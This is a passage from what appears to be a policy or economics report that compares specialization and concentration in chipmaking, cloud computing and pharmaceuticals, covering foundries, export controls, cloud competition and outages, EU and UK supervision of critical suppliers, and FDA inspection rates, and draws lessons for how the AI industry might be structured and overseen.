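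A foundry can spread this cost over many customers, and it also faces less risk than any one of them. Suppose a chip needs either 4,000 or 16,000 wafers a month, with equal probability. A company that builds a fab for that chip alone needs capacity for 16,000 wafers a month and has a 50 percent chance of using only a quarter of it. Suppose instead that a foundry makes ten such chips for ten customers whose sales are unrelated. Its expected output is 100,000 wafers a month, with a standard deviation of about 19,000, or 19 percent of the expected total, compared with 60 percent for the single chip. Real foundries gain less than this, because demand for different chips tends to rise and fall together.

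Macher and colleagues add that design cycles became shorter and product lives harder to predict, which made building a fab for one product even riskier. They also argue that market growth let specialists reach an efficient size. Chips are thus a good example of George Stigler's argument about specialization.

### A factory with no chips of its own

In the early 1980s, integrated companies made chips for outsiders only as a sideline. If their own products started selling well, they no longer had capacity to spare. They also tended to claim some or all of the rights to the chips they made, which start-ups didn't want to accept.

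Mead couldn't interest Silicon Valley in a better arrangement, but one of his doctoral students, Marina Chen, wrote to an official at Taiwan's state industrial research institute, and Mead made his case there in the winter of 1981–82. The institute hired Morris Chang, a veteran of Texas Instruments, in 1985. A few weeks after he arrived, a government minister asked him to start a semiconductor company. Chang founded TSMC in 1987 with money from the Taiwanese government, the Dutch company Philips and private investors.

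TSMC was the first pure-play foundry, a company that makes only other companies' designs. It had almost no customers at first because hardly any fabless companies existed. But Chang had met many designers who wanted to leave their employers and couldn't raise the money for a fab. He guessed that they would start companies if somebody else owned the factory. He later said he had hoped for a fabless industry but had not foreseen it.

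TSMC's lack of products also removed the usual motive for foreclosure, since it could only lose orders by serving a customer badly.

### Forty years to reach half of sales

Fabless companies gained market share slowly. Macher and colleagues report the earliest figures, and the later ones come mostly from the market researcher IC Insights, through its own *Fabless Suppliers Play Increasing Role in IC Market*, Semiconductor Digest, and New Electronics' *Fabless suppliers account for 34.8% of global IC sales*. The most recent figure is from TechInsights' *McClean Report June 2025* (2025).

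| Year | Fabless share of sales | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | just under 4% | Macher and colleagues |
| 1999 | just over 7% | IC Insights |
| 2004 | over 15% | Macher and colleagues |
| 2010 | 24% | TechInsights |
| 2012 | 27.8% | IC Insights |
| 2019 | 29.9% | Semiconductor Digest |
| 2020 | 32.8% | Semiconductor Digest |
| 2021 | 34.8% | New Electronics |
| 2024 | 50% | TechInsights |

The series is rough because Macher and colleagues count all semiconductor revenue, while the others count only integrated circuits. It also depends heavily on memory chips, which fabless companies hardly sell, so the fabless share fell when memory prices rose sharply in 2017 and 2018. IC Insights had forecast in 2013 that the share would reach at least a third by 2017, but it did not reach that level until 2021.

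Much of the jump after 2021 came from AI, and from NVIDIA in particular. TrendForce's *AI Compute Demand Drives 44% YoY Growth* (2026) puts the 2025 revenue of the ten largest fabless companies at $359.4 billion. TelecomLead's *AI Chip Boom Powers Fabless IC Growth as NVIDIA Extends Market Leadership* puts NVIDIA's revenue at $205.7 billion, or 57 percent of that total. The fabless share can therefore rise because one designer's revenue grows quickly, even if no other company gives up its factories.

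The semiconductor industry's slow change is also a reason to be cautious about judging the AI industry by its present shape. TSMC entered the top ten semiconductor companies by sales in 2006, nineteen years after its founding. In 2004, a careful academic study still described the industry as mature, with entry slowing somewhat.

### Why some companies kept their factories

Half of semiconductor sales in 2024 still went to companies that make their own chips. Kapoor (2013), in *Persistence of Integration in the Face of Specialization*, used company-level data to study how integrated producers survived. Those that stayed integrated put more effort into systemic innovations, which require changes to several stages of production at once. They also traded more with specialists, buying inputs from them and dealing with them in the markets between stages. Many of the survivors thus moved towards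 tapered integration. Kapoor argues that these two advantages may offset the extra cost of doing everything in-house.

An earlier study, *What Firms Make vs. What They Know* (Kapoor and Adner 2012), tests part of this in memory chips. It covers all 36 companies that competed in DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, from 1974 to 2005, through 12 product generations. It measures how quickly each company brought each new generation to market. DRAM from different makers is nearly identical, so a slow company was probably not just taking time to build a better product.

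For each generation, Kapoor and Adner recorded which companies produced the key components themselves and how much the others knew about the components they bought. They also classified generations by whether the components only improved or the links between them changed too, which they call architectural change. The analysis adjusts for the possibility that companies chose to integrate because they were already good at it.

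Integrated companies were faster on average, and their lead was larger when the change was architectural. Companies that bought their components could make up some of the difference by learning a lot about those components, but this helped companies that bought every component much more than those that made some and bought others.

The result is informative, but it concerns the boundary between a chip maker and its component suppliers rather than the one between chip design and manufacturing. Macher and colleagues also expect integration to help most in DRAM, so the advantage is probably smaller for other products.

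*Integrative Capabilities, Vertical Integration, and Innovation Over Successive Technology Lifecycles* (2016) offers another explanation, arguing that a company may rationally stay integrated even while conditions clearly favour cheaper specialists. If the ability to coordinate stages is hard to rebuild, keeping it through a bad period can benefit the company when the technology next changes. Companies in the simulation of computer makers had similar difficulty starting again.

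A standard interface made it easier for fabless companies to work with separate foundries, but the two still had to cooperate closely. *Collaborative Innovation in the Global Semiconductor Industry* (Kapoor, 2012) reports a 2010 survey of 62 fabless companies. On average, 18 percent of the blocks in their designs came from the foundry's own library, and 12 percent of their engineers worked on manufacturing and testing, although the companies had no factories. Moving a product to a new manufacturing process added about three months to its development.

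### The advice to copy Japan

In the 1980s American chip companies lost a lot of market share to Japanese ones, and many analysts blamed the structure of the American industry. In 1989 an MIT commission called the independent American chip makers "too fragmented" and recommended consolidation. Others wanted to imitate the Japanese *keiretsu*, groups of affiliated companies with lasting ties, which are a form of quasi-integration.

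Langlois and Steinmueller think this was a misreading. They argue that no structure is always best. A country's companies do well when their inherited skills and organization happen to fit current conditions, and those skills are slow to learn and hard to abandon. They emphasize who buys chips and what they use them for. Macher and colleagues give an example from the following decade, when personal computers dominated demand for chips and American companies largely controlled the PC's design.

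The rankings that Kuan and West reproduce support their argument. In 1990, just after the MIT commission reported, six of the ten largest semiconductor companies were Japanese. In 2018 Toshiba was the only Japanese company left in the top ten, which also included TSMC and three American fabless companies (Broadcom, Qualcomm and NVIDIA). The commission's recommendation of more integration was badly timed, because the industry was about to shift toward specialized companies.

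The argument explains the past better than it predicts the future. Saying that the outcome depends on the circumstances is compatible with nearly every outcome, unless someone specifies in advance which circumstances matter. For AI, the most useful part of the argument is probably its attention to demand. If most spending moved from chatbots to robots, for example, quite different companies could have the right skills.

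### Specialized, and down to one supplier

Separating chip design from manufacturing made it cheap to start a design company. Macher and colleagues count 640 fabless companies in 2002, 475 of them in the United States, and mention at least 300 more that nobody had verified. Manufacturing became more concentrated, because only foundries with enough customers could afford to build the next factory. AMD spun off its fabs in 2009 as GlobalFoundries, which took over IBM's in 2014 and later stopped trying to make the most advanced chips.

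Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of them. TSMC's share is smaller under broader definitions of the market. Tom's Hardware's *Global semiconductor foundry market hit a record $320 billion in 2025* gives it 38 percent of a total that includes chip packaging and some integrated manufacturers. TSMC grew 36 percent in 2025, while most of the market grew 8 percent.

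Lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern onto silicon with light, is even more concentrated. The smallest features need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. ASML bought one of its suppliers, the light-source maker Cymer, in 2013 to speed up this technology, but it makes no chips, and TSMC sells no chips of its own design. Both companies are highly specialized and are chokepoints in the supply chain.

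ICLE argues that market shares are misleading in this industry because leadership is only a temporary reward for successful innovation. Intel's history partly supports this, as it led the sales rankings in 1995, 2000, 2006 and 2011 and has since fallen well behind in manufacturing. But fifteen years is a long time for a regulator or a customer with no alternative. Chokepoints are also vulnerable to accidents and natural disasters. The Carnegie Endowment describes how an earthquake and a factory fire in Japan and a drought in Taiwan disrupted chip supplies around 2021.

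### Export controls and the few suppliers

Governments have used these chokepoints to control who gets advanced chips. This is a form of oversight, but it aims to limit a rival country's capabilities rather than to check that products are safe.

The American rules reach foreign chipmakers through their equipment, since almost every advanced fab in the world uses some American machines or software. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with that technology, even if no American company is party to the sale. In May 2020 it used this rule to require foreign fabs with American equipment to get a licence before making chips designed by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Sales at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, fell 81 percent in 2021, according to New Electronics.

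In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Netherlands and Japan added equipment restrictions in 2023. The Dutch government had already withheld the licence ASML needed to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. A few governments and perhaps a dozen companies could thus affect what thousands of Chinese buyers and designers were able to do. The same rules would have been very hard to enforce if there had been hundreds of leading-edge foundries.

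The method has clear limits. HiSilicon's sales more than doubled in 2024, as TechInsights reports, because Huawei had found manufacturing capacity inside China. A country cut off by a chokepoint has a strong reason to build its own capacity. NVIDIA also designed weaker chips for China that stayed under the legal thresholds, so the American government had to keep revising the thresholds.

Foundries also often can't easily tell who will own the chips they make, even though they see the whole design and can count the transistors. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, apparently ordered through another Chinese company. In January 2025 the United States told foundries to presume that certain advanced designs were restricted unless an approved company vouched for them.

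The controls also govern only who has hardware, so a regulator can't use them to determine whether a model trained on legally bought chips is dangerous.

### What carries over to AI

The economics of chip factories apply quite well to AI. Training a frontier model has a high and rising fixed cost, which smaller companies would rather share than bear alone. Cursor acted like a fabless chip company when it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's model and spent its own money on what set its product apart.

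AI doesn't yet have a clear equivalent of TSMC. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models to application companies and also sell competing applications, much like the integrated chip makers of 1983, which made other companies' chips as a sideline. Cursor's trouble with OpenAI resembles the problem Chang's designers faced. A frontier developer that promised never to sell applications could attract many customers who worry about competing with their supplier, but it would give up revenue that its rivals use to train their next models.

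Control through a chokepoint, as in semiconductors, carries over to AI only for hardware. Lithography machines are enormous, and ASML knows where each one went. But once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them without going through a supplier who could refuse.

The comparison with AI is weakest at the interface. Kuan and West cite a review of 142 studies which found that this kind of specialization was most common and most efficient where technology changes slowly, whereas AI is changing quickly. Even in chips, the division of work may be weakening. TechInsights' *Reinventing the IDM in the AI Era* (2026) argues that performance increasingly depends on how processors, memory and the connections between them fit together in one package.

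NVIDIA's CUDA is the closest thing to a standard between models and chips. It has long been stable, and software written for one generation of NVIDIA's chips generally runs on the next. But it belongs to one seller and makes it easier to stay with NVIDIA, unlike Mead and Conway's rules, which let a designer change factories. Programming frameworks such as PyTorch hide many of the differences between chips, and developers do run large models on other companies' hardware. Getting full speed out of a different chip still takes a lot of specialist work, so the interface between models and chips is perhaps halfway to the one between chip designers and factories.

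Switching models looks much easier than switching foundries, because models take in and return text. Grok Build, for example, can offer models from several companies in the same editor. But a foundry's rules let a designer check, before anyone makes the chip, whether the factory can build it. There are no comparable rules for predicting how a model will behave in a new product or after a downstream modifier has trained it further. The companies on either side have to find out by testing, and test again whenever one of them changes its part.

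## The case of cloud computing

Twenty years ago, a company that wanted to run a website or a payroll system usually had to buy its own servers. According to Tech Policy Press, the commercial cloud began in 2006, when Amazon launched Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. Customers have been giving up their own machines ever since. Users specialized, while a few large companies came to dominate supply. The largest suppliers later began to design their own chips.

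### Why companies gave up their data centres

Renting helps most when demand is uneven. Suppose an online shop needs 100 servers for most of the month and 1,000 during a three-day sale. If it owns 1,000 servers, it pays for 720,000 server-hours in a 30-day month, compared with 136,800 if it rents. Renting is cheaper even if each rented hour costs five times as much as an owned one.

A company that runs the same machines at the same load day and night does not get this benefit, which helps explain why the move to the cloud is incomplete. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that 36 percent of computing workloads ran in the cloud in 2025, the same share as on companies' own premises.

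Moving to the cloud can take years. Netflix decided to move to AWS after a database failure in August 2008 stopped it from shipping DVDs for three days, and it finished in January 2016. By then Amazon was selling a competing video service, so Netflix had accepted a rival as its main supplier of computing, much as Cursor does when it buys models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Netflix kept its own network for delivering video, so this is another case of tapered integration.

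### How the hyperscalers moved into chips

Cloud computing shifted demand from thousands of small server buyers to a few that were large enough to pass the break-even point for designing their own chips.

Amazon bought the Israeli chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and used its chips for background tasks, such as moving data between machines and dividing each server among several customers. These tasks had taken up part of each server's main processor. If they took up a tenth of it, to use an invented figure, moving them to a separate chip would give the owner of a million servers the equivalent of 100,000 more to rent out. The owner of 1,000 servers would gain only 100, far too few to cover the cost of designing a chip.

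Amazon released a general-purpose processor, Graviton, in 2018, and AI chips after that. Google began using its own AI processor, the TPU, in its data centres in 2015 and has rented it to outside customers since 2018. Microsoft announced its own chips in 2023. All three leave manufacturing to foundries such as TSMC and still buy NVIDIA's GPUs, so their integration is partial and limited to chip design.

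In its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority describes Microsoft, AWS and Google as strong vertically integrated providers of computing for AI. It includes in this their partnerships with model developers, which are a form of quasi-integration. Other cloud providers are much weaker in this respect.

So specialization at one boundary of the stack led to integration at another. Whether the cloud is a precedent for specialization or integration in AI therefore depends on which boundary is being compared.

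### Market shares and what they measure

Published cloud market shares depend on how each source defines the market. Synergy Research Group, a market researcher, counts worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure, including privately hosted clouds. The CMA looked only at the UK and the European Economic Area. It split the market into infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is raw processing, storage and networking, and platform as a service (PaaS), which adds tools for building and running applications. The CMA publishes its shares as ranges.

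| Period and market | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, IaaS, UK and EEA (CMA) | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| 2024, PaaS, UK and EEA (CMA) | 10–20% | 20–30% | 5–10% |
| Third quarter of 2025, worldwide (Synergy) | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, worldwide (Synergy) | 28% | 21% | 14% |

The third-quarter figures come from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) and the fourth-quarter ones from TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. In the fourth-quarter figures, AWS and Microsoft together had 49 percent of sales, so it takes three companies to make up half.

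The three companies' combined share rose from 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023 to 62 percent a year later and 63 percent a year after that, while the market grew from $68 billion to $107 billion a quarter. By the second quarter of 2026 their share was 67 percent, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). AWS had lost two points over the year and Google had gained two. Rapid growth therefore allowed competition among the three, but other providers' combined share still fell.

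### What the British investigation found

British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. Fewer than 1 percent of customers change provider in a year, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that many think moving costs more than it is worth. Microsoft and AWS earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years.

Some of the obstacles to switching providers are technical. Each provider's services have their own features and interfaces, so a customer who leaves has to rebuild part of its software and retrain its staff. The main commercial obstacle is egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their cloud. If the fee is 7 pence per gigabyte, a customer that spends £100,000 a year and stores 300 terabytes would pay £21,000 to move its data elsewhere, while one that spends the same but stores 10 terabytes would pay £700. The CMA found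 that egress fees are most burdensome for customers who store a lot of data and for smaller customers.

Microsoft's software licences raised a different concern. Many businesses depend on Windows Server and the database product SQL Server, and run them in the cloud. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for such software than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers, which is foreclosure by price. It also estimated AWS's and Google's profit margins on services that include the software and found them consistent with partial foreclosure, though it cautioned that margins alone are not conclusive.

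The regulator rejected some complaints. It decided that discounts for committing to a level of spending did no harm in their current form, because rivals could profitably match them. It took a similar view of free credits for new customers, but warned that larger ones could become a problem. AI had also not yet changed competition between clouds very much. Rented AI chips can't replace ordinary cloud services, and their customers were mostly a small number of model developers.

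To illustrate the scale, the CMA calculated that prices 5 percent above a competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year. It didn't claim to have measured an overcharge of that size.

### What happened next

The investigators recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the regulator impose binding rules on them. Instead, in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (March 2026), the board accepted voluntary steps from both companies. They agreed to drop egress fees for customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds at once. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

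The board had seen no material progress on Microsoft's licences, however, and opened a formal investigation of its business software in May.

The CMA checked AWS's and Microsoft's progress in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). Both companies had dropped the switching fees and begun linking their data centres to Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move systems between them, and it has kept open the option of a full cloud investigation. It also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. Microsoft disagrees and says that all its products work with those of other companies. The decision is due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, 2026, *Proposed decision*).

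*Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) calls the end of egress fees "benignly unproductive" and argues that lawmakers should address how hyperscalers bundle their products. The CMA's evidence partly supports this view, since fees were only one of several obstacles to switching. But nobody has yet published a new switching rate, and the regulator was still collecting developers' answers on how easily they can switch until 3 December (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026). If the rate is still below 1 percent in 2027, the case for addressing bundling will be much stronger.

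### Who answers for security

When a company rents computers from a cloud provider, the two divide the work of keeping them secure. Cloud companies call this shared responsibility. The division depends on what the customer rents.

| Task | Rented server | Managed platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware and the software that divides up servers | Provider | Provider | Provider |
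| Operating system and its security updates | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Application code | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| User accounts, permissions and data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

In 2019, an intruder got through a badly configured firewall on the AWS systems of the American bank Capital One and copied data on about 100 million people in the United States. Configuring the firewall was the customer's job. A banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million, and Amazon paid none of it, though critics argued that Amazon could have made the mistake harder to commit.

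The division works fairly well because engineers can tell which party is responsible for a fault, such as an unpatched operating system. A similar table for AI models that one company trained and another altered would have to list both companies as responsible for many of the items.

### One audit for thousands of customers

Customers still need some assurance about the provider's side. If 5,000 of them each sent auditors to the same provider once a year, the provider would receive 20 visits every working day, and the visitors would themselves become a security risk.

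Cloud companies instead hire an independent accounting firm to produce one report for all their customers. The best-known kind is the SOC 2 report, which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a "type 1" report, the auditors assess whether the provider's controls are well designed on a given date. For a "type 2" report, they test whether the controls worked over a period, usually six to twelve months. Customers typically receive a copy under a confidentiality agreement. The report lists the controls that customers must operate themselves.

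Relying on a cloud provider's audit report saves customers a great deal of work, but the provider chooses and pays the auditor, helps decide which services the report covers, and can leave out its subcontractors. An auditor's mistake affects every customer who relies on the report, and customers who file it without reading it learn nothing. For these reasons, the European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines told banks not to rely solely on such reports over time for their critical functions.

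Reuse also depends on every customer getting the same thing. Thousands of companies share one data centre with the same guards and locks, but each company that modifies an AI model ends up with a different model.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Audits and contracts did not prevent the failure that began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, in AWS's northern Virginia region. According to Amazon's account, it started with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use to keep their own records. Software finds the database through an entry in DNS, the internet's address book. Amazon ran several copies of the program that updated this entry, so that another could take over if one failed. One copy was running unusually slowly and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old list during routine clean-up, which left the entry empty, and the automatic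 system could not repair it.

Engineers restored the entry in under three hours. But AWS's system for starting new servers depended on the database and had fallen badly behind, so full recovery took until the following afternoon. Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and Lloyds Bank in the UK were among the services that failed. Some customers with systems in other regions had trouble too, because AWS ran certain worldwide functions from Virginia.

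The cloud may still be at least as reliable as what it replaced. Suppose 1,000 companies each own a data centre that fails for one day a year. On an average day, about three are down. If they all move to one provider that fails for one day every five years, each company has a fifth of the downtime, so each is right to move. But when the provider fails, all 1,000 stop together. No single customer has much reason to take that risk into account, which is the usual argument for letting a public authority supervise the provider directly.

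Suppliers also cause a substantial minority of failures in finance. They account for a third of technology failures in the first annual report under the EU's new rules, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). The European Central Bank puts their share of cyber incidents at euro area banks at about one in five, according to *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026). These figures don't measure how many banks a single incident stopped.

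### How the EU supervises critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers roughly 20,000 financial companies and lets supervisors examine the technology companies that many of them depend on. The European Banking Authority, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, and the European Securities and Markets Authority share this task.

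1. Each financial company keeps a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. The three authorities collect these registers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains.
2. The authorities assess suppliers by the criteria in Article 31. They consider how much a large failure would disrupt financial services, how important the supplier's clients are to the financial system, how far those clients rely on it for critical functions (including through subcontractors), and how hard it would be to replace.
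3. They notify the suppliers that they consider critical, which can respond with a reasoned statement, according to Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm.
4. They designate the critical suppliers. The first list, of 18 November 2025, has 19 companies, according to another law firm, HSF Kramer. It includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but also IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group, as Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports.
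5. One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer of each supplier, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* describes. It can demand documents, carry out inspections, and assess how the company handles security, incidents and subcontracting.
6. The lead overseer issues recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't.

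A supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day and €500 million in total, or 0.5 percent of annual turnover.

The recommendations carry no such penalty. If a supplier ignores them, the authorities can say so publicly, and as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service. That threat is weakest against the companies the law targets, because a supplier counts as critical partly for being hard to replace.

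Staffing and geography also limit the regime. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the central staff at about 30 supervisors, fewer than two per company, although national authorities also contribute to the examination teams. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the authorities will have over American cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

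DORA also excludes suppliers that serve only their own corporate group from its special regime, so a bank that builds its own cloud stays under its banking supervisor. Supervisors therefore oversee an integrated supplier through its owner. When suppliers are specialized, supervisors oversee a few of them in addition to the many financial companies that use them, and those companies remain responsible for managing their suppliers.

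The UK has a similar regime, in which the Treasury designates companies as critical third parties. Three regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), began overseeing AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle on 13 July 2026 (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The list grew to nine companies in November (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

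Financial supervisors may oversee AI companies next. A British parliamentary committee said in January 2026 that the Treasury should designate the major AI providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). EU supervisors also expect AI companies to come under direct DORA supervision, according to Seyfferth's *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (2026). That would give supervisors access to the companies, but for a narrow purpose. The British regime, for instance, covers only the resilience of services to financial firms, so an examiner would check whether a model stays available but have no mandate to test it for dangerous abilities.

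### Clouds that only do AI

Since about 2023, a group of newer companies, often called neoclouds, has grown quickly by renting out GPUs. Their combined revenue passed $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, up 205 percent in a year, according to Synergy figures in *Microsoft, Google chip away at Amazon's cloud dominance as neoclouds rise*, an article in the investor's newsletter FastForward. The largest, CoreWeave, grew from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years and joined the top ten cloud providers.

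This weakens the idea that nobody can enter the cloud market any more. A company that can borrow enough money and obtain enough GPUs can become a serious supplier of AI compute without first building the hundreds of other services that AWS sells. Model developers, who buy in bulk and employ their own engineers, need those services less than ordinary businesses do.

The arrival of neoclouds such as CoreWeave hasn't made the wider cloud market less concentrated. CoreWeave's revenue of $1.5 billion was a little over 1 percent of cloud spending in the fourth quarter of 2025, and the three hyperscalers' combined share has risen since. The neoclouds also depend on a small number of suppliers and customers. They mostly rent out NVIDIA's chips, and Microsoft alone provided 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. If Microsoft and other large customers finish enough data centres of their own, demand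 for the neoclouds could fall quickly.

Supervisors have also paid less attention to neoclouds. The EU's list of 19 critical suppliers under DORA includes none, because it covers companies that banks depend on, and neoclouds sell mostly to AI developers. A neocloud could therefore host the training of a frontier model without being on the list.

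## The case of pharmaceuticals

In the 1970s a large drug company such as Merck or Eli Lilly did most of its own work. It searched for new drugs, ran the trials, made the products in its own factories and sold them to doctors through its own sales force. Today the same company may buy a promising drug from a small biotechnology company, hire a contract research organization (CRO) to run the trials and pay a contract manufacturer to produce it. It usually keeps only the work of winning approval and marketing the drug.

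The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated the industry throughout this change, and it publishes the number of factories it oversees and inspections it conducts. The chip and cloud computing industries don't offer comparable evidence of how specialization affects a regulator.

### How drug companies handed over the work

Genentech started in California in 1976, and two years later its scientists and a hospital research centre got bacteria to produce human insulin. The company had no sales force and had never taken a drug through approval, so it licensed the insulin to Eli Lilly, which dominated the American insulin market. Lilly won approval in 1982 and paid Genentech royalties.

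Drug companies began to outsource trials at about the same time. Dennis Gillings, a statistician at the University of North Carolina, founded Quintiles in 1982 to analyse trial data for them. CROs like Quintiles later took on recruiting hospitals, checking their records and managing whole trials. Contract manufacturers such as Lonza and Catalent also grew, partly by buying factories that drug companies no longer wanted.

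By 2020 a company could bring a drug to market while contracting out most of the work. Moderna had never sold a product when it began testing its covid vaccine. PPD, a contract research organization, helped it run the main trial, which had about 30,000 volunteers. Lonza made much of the active ingredient, and Catalent filled vials. Moderna also made some of the ingredient in its own plant, and this mix of in-house and outside production is called tapered integration.

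### Why they stopped doing everything

Ideas are hard to sell because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, a buyer can't judge an idea without hearing it and has no need to pay once he has heard it. A patent solves this problem by letting the seller disclose the invention and still stop others from using it. Patents work unusually well for drugs because a patent can claim a particular molecule, and a rival who sells that molecule plainly infringes it. The US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 also let universities own patents on government-funded research, which gave biotechnology companies a large supply of inventions to license.

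The cost of approval explains why so many of these companies sell themselves to larger ones. Since 1962 American law has required companies to show with controlled trials that a drug works, and most drugs fail. Using confidential cost data from drug companies, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues at Tufts University estimated in 2016 that about 12 percent of drugs entering trials win approval, and that each success costs $2.6 billion once the failures and the cost of capital are included. A 2020 study by Olivier Wouters and colleagues, which used public filings, estimated a median cost nearer $1 billion.

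At a 12 percent success rate, a company with one drug in trials has an 88 percent chance of getting no approvals. For a company with 40 unrelated drugs, that chance is about 0.6 percent (0.88 to the 40th power), and it can expect nearly five approvals. The large company can absorb a failure that would ruin the small one, so both gain when the small one sells to the large one.

Scale matters more for trials and production. A late-stage trial may need staff at hundreds of hospitals, but only for two or three years. A CRO can then move those people to another customer's trial, much as a foundry fills its factory with many designers' chips. Large companies have a good reason to keep marketing in-house, since one sales force can sell several drugs to the same doctors.

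### Three counts of the same factories

Outsourcing helped to spread production across many more plants, and three sources count the plants differently. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts the plants that the FDA considered subject to inspection in *Drug Safety* (2024). The other two counts come from the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* and *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, both for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

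| What the count covers | United States | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants subject to inspection, January 2024 (GAO) | 1,980 | 2,763 | 4,743 |
| Sites making human drugs, September 2025 (FDA quality report) | 3,375 | 2,578 | 5,953 |
| All registered drug plants, September 2025 (FDA inspections report) | 8,895 | 4,816 | 13,711 |

The middle row includes 1,704 makers of medical gases such as oxygen, almost all of them American. The last row adds blood centres, makers of medicated animal feed and others. Excluding the gas makers, roughly 60 percent of the sites that make human drugs for Americans are abroad. Production of active ingredients has moved abroad the most. GAO reported that in March 2021, 73 percent of the plants making them for the American market were overseas, compared with 52 percent of those making finished drugs.

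These figures don't separate contractors' plants from plants that drug companies own. They show the combined effect of outsourcing, the growth of generic drugs and the search for cheaper places to manufacture. A fully integrated company could also have built its factories in India.

### How many plants the FDA inspects

The last column of this table shows the number of foreign inspections divided by the number of foreign plants. The plant count is from January 2024 for the years 2019 to 2023 and from September 2025 for the two later years.

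| Fiscal year | US inspections | Foreign inspections | Total | Foreign inspections per 100 foreign plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 694 | 977 | 1,671 | 35 |
| 2020 | 376 | 374 | 750 | 14 |
| 2021 | 306 | 59 | 365 | 2 |
| 2022 | 487 | 276 | 763 | 10 |
| 2023 | 444 | 621 | 1,065 | 22 |
| 2024 | 432 | 540 | 972 | 21 |
| 2025 | 702 | 546 | 1,248 | 21 |

The figures up to 2023 come from GAO, and the later ones come from the FDA's quality report. The later figures leave out the FDA's pre-approval inspections, so the apparent fall after 2023 may not be real. The FDA also inspects some plants more than once a year, so the share of foreign plants it reaches is somewhat lower than the figure in the last column.

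The pandemic explains the collapse in 2020 and 2021, but not why the 2023 total was still 36 percent below that of 2019. At the 2023 rate, the FDA would take between four and five years to visit every foreign plant once. The rate for American plants was also 22 per 100, with 444 inspections for 1,980 plants. The FDA used to inspect a much smaller share of foreign plants, about 7 percent a year according to testimony to Congress in late 2007.

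Inspection rates vary widely around the foreign average. In 2023 the FDA made 36 inspections per 100 plants in India, 18 in China and 10 in Germany, where it can often rely on the German authorities.

Shared factories also save the regulator some work. A routine inspection examines how a plant controls its materials, equipment and laboratories, and those systems may serve many drugs. The FDA's product list has about 18,800 approved applications for brand-name, generic and biological drugs, and about 3,200 sites make at least one of those drugs. If every product had its own factory, inspectors would have far more places to visit.

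### Too few inspectors

The FDA blames the shortfall in inspections on a shortage of experienced staff. It had 25 vacant drug investigator posts in November 2021 and 51 in June 2024. In between, it had 55 in fiscal year 2022 and 73 in 2023, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs.

Most vacancies were in the main pool of about 230 investigators, where the vacancy rate rose from 9 to 16 percent. The rate was higher in the offices closest to the foreign plants, where four of the seven posts in India and seven of the nine in China were vacant.

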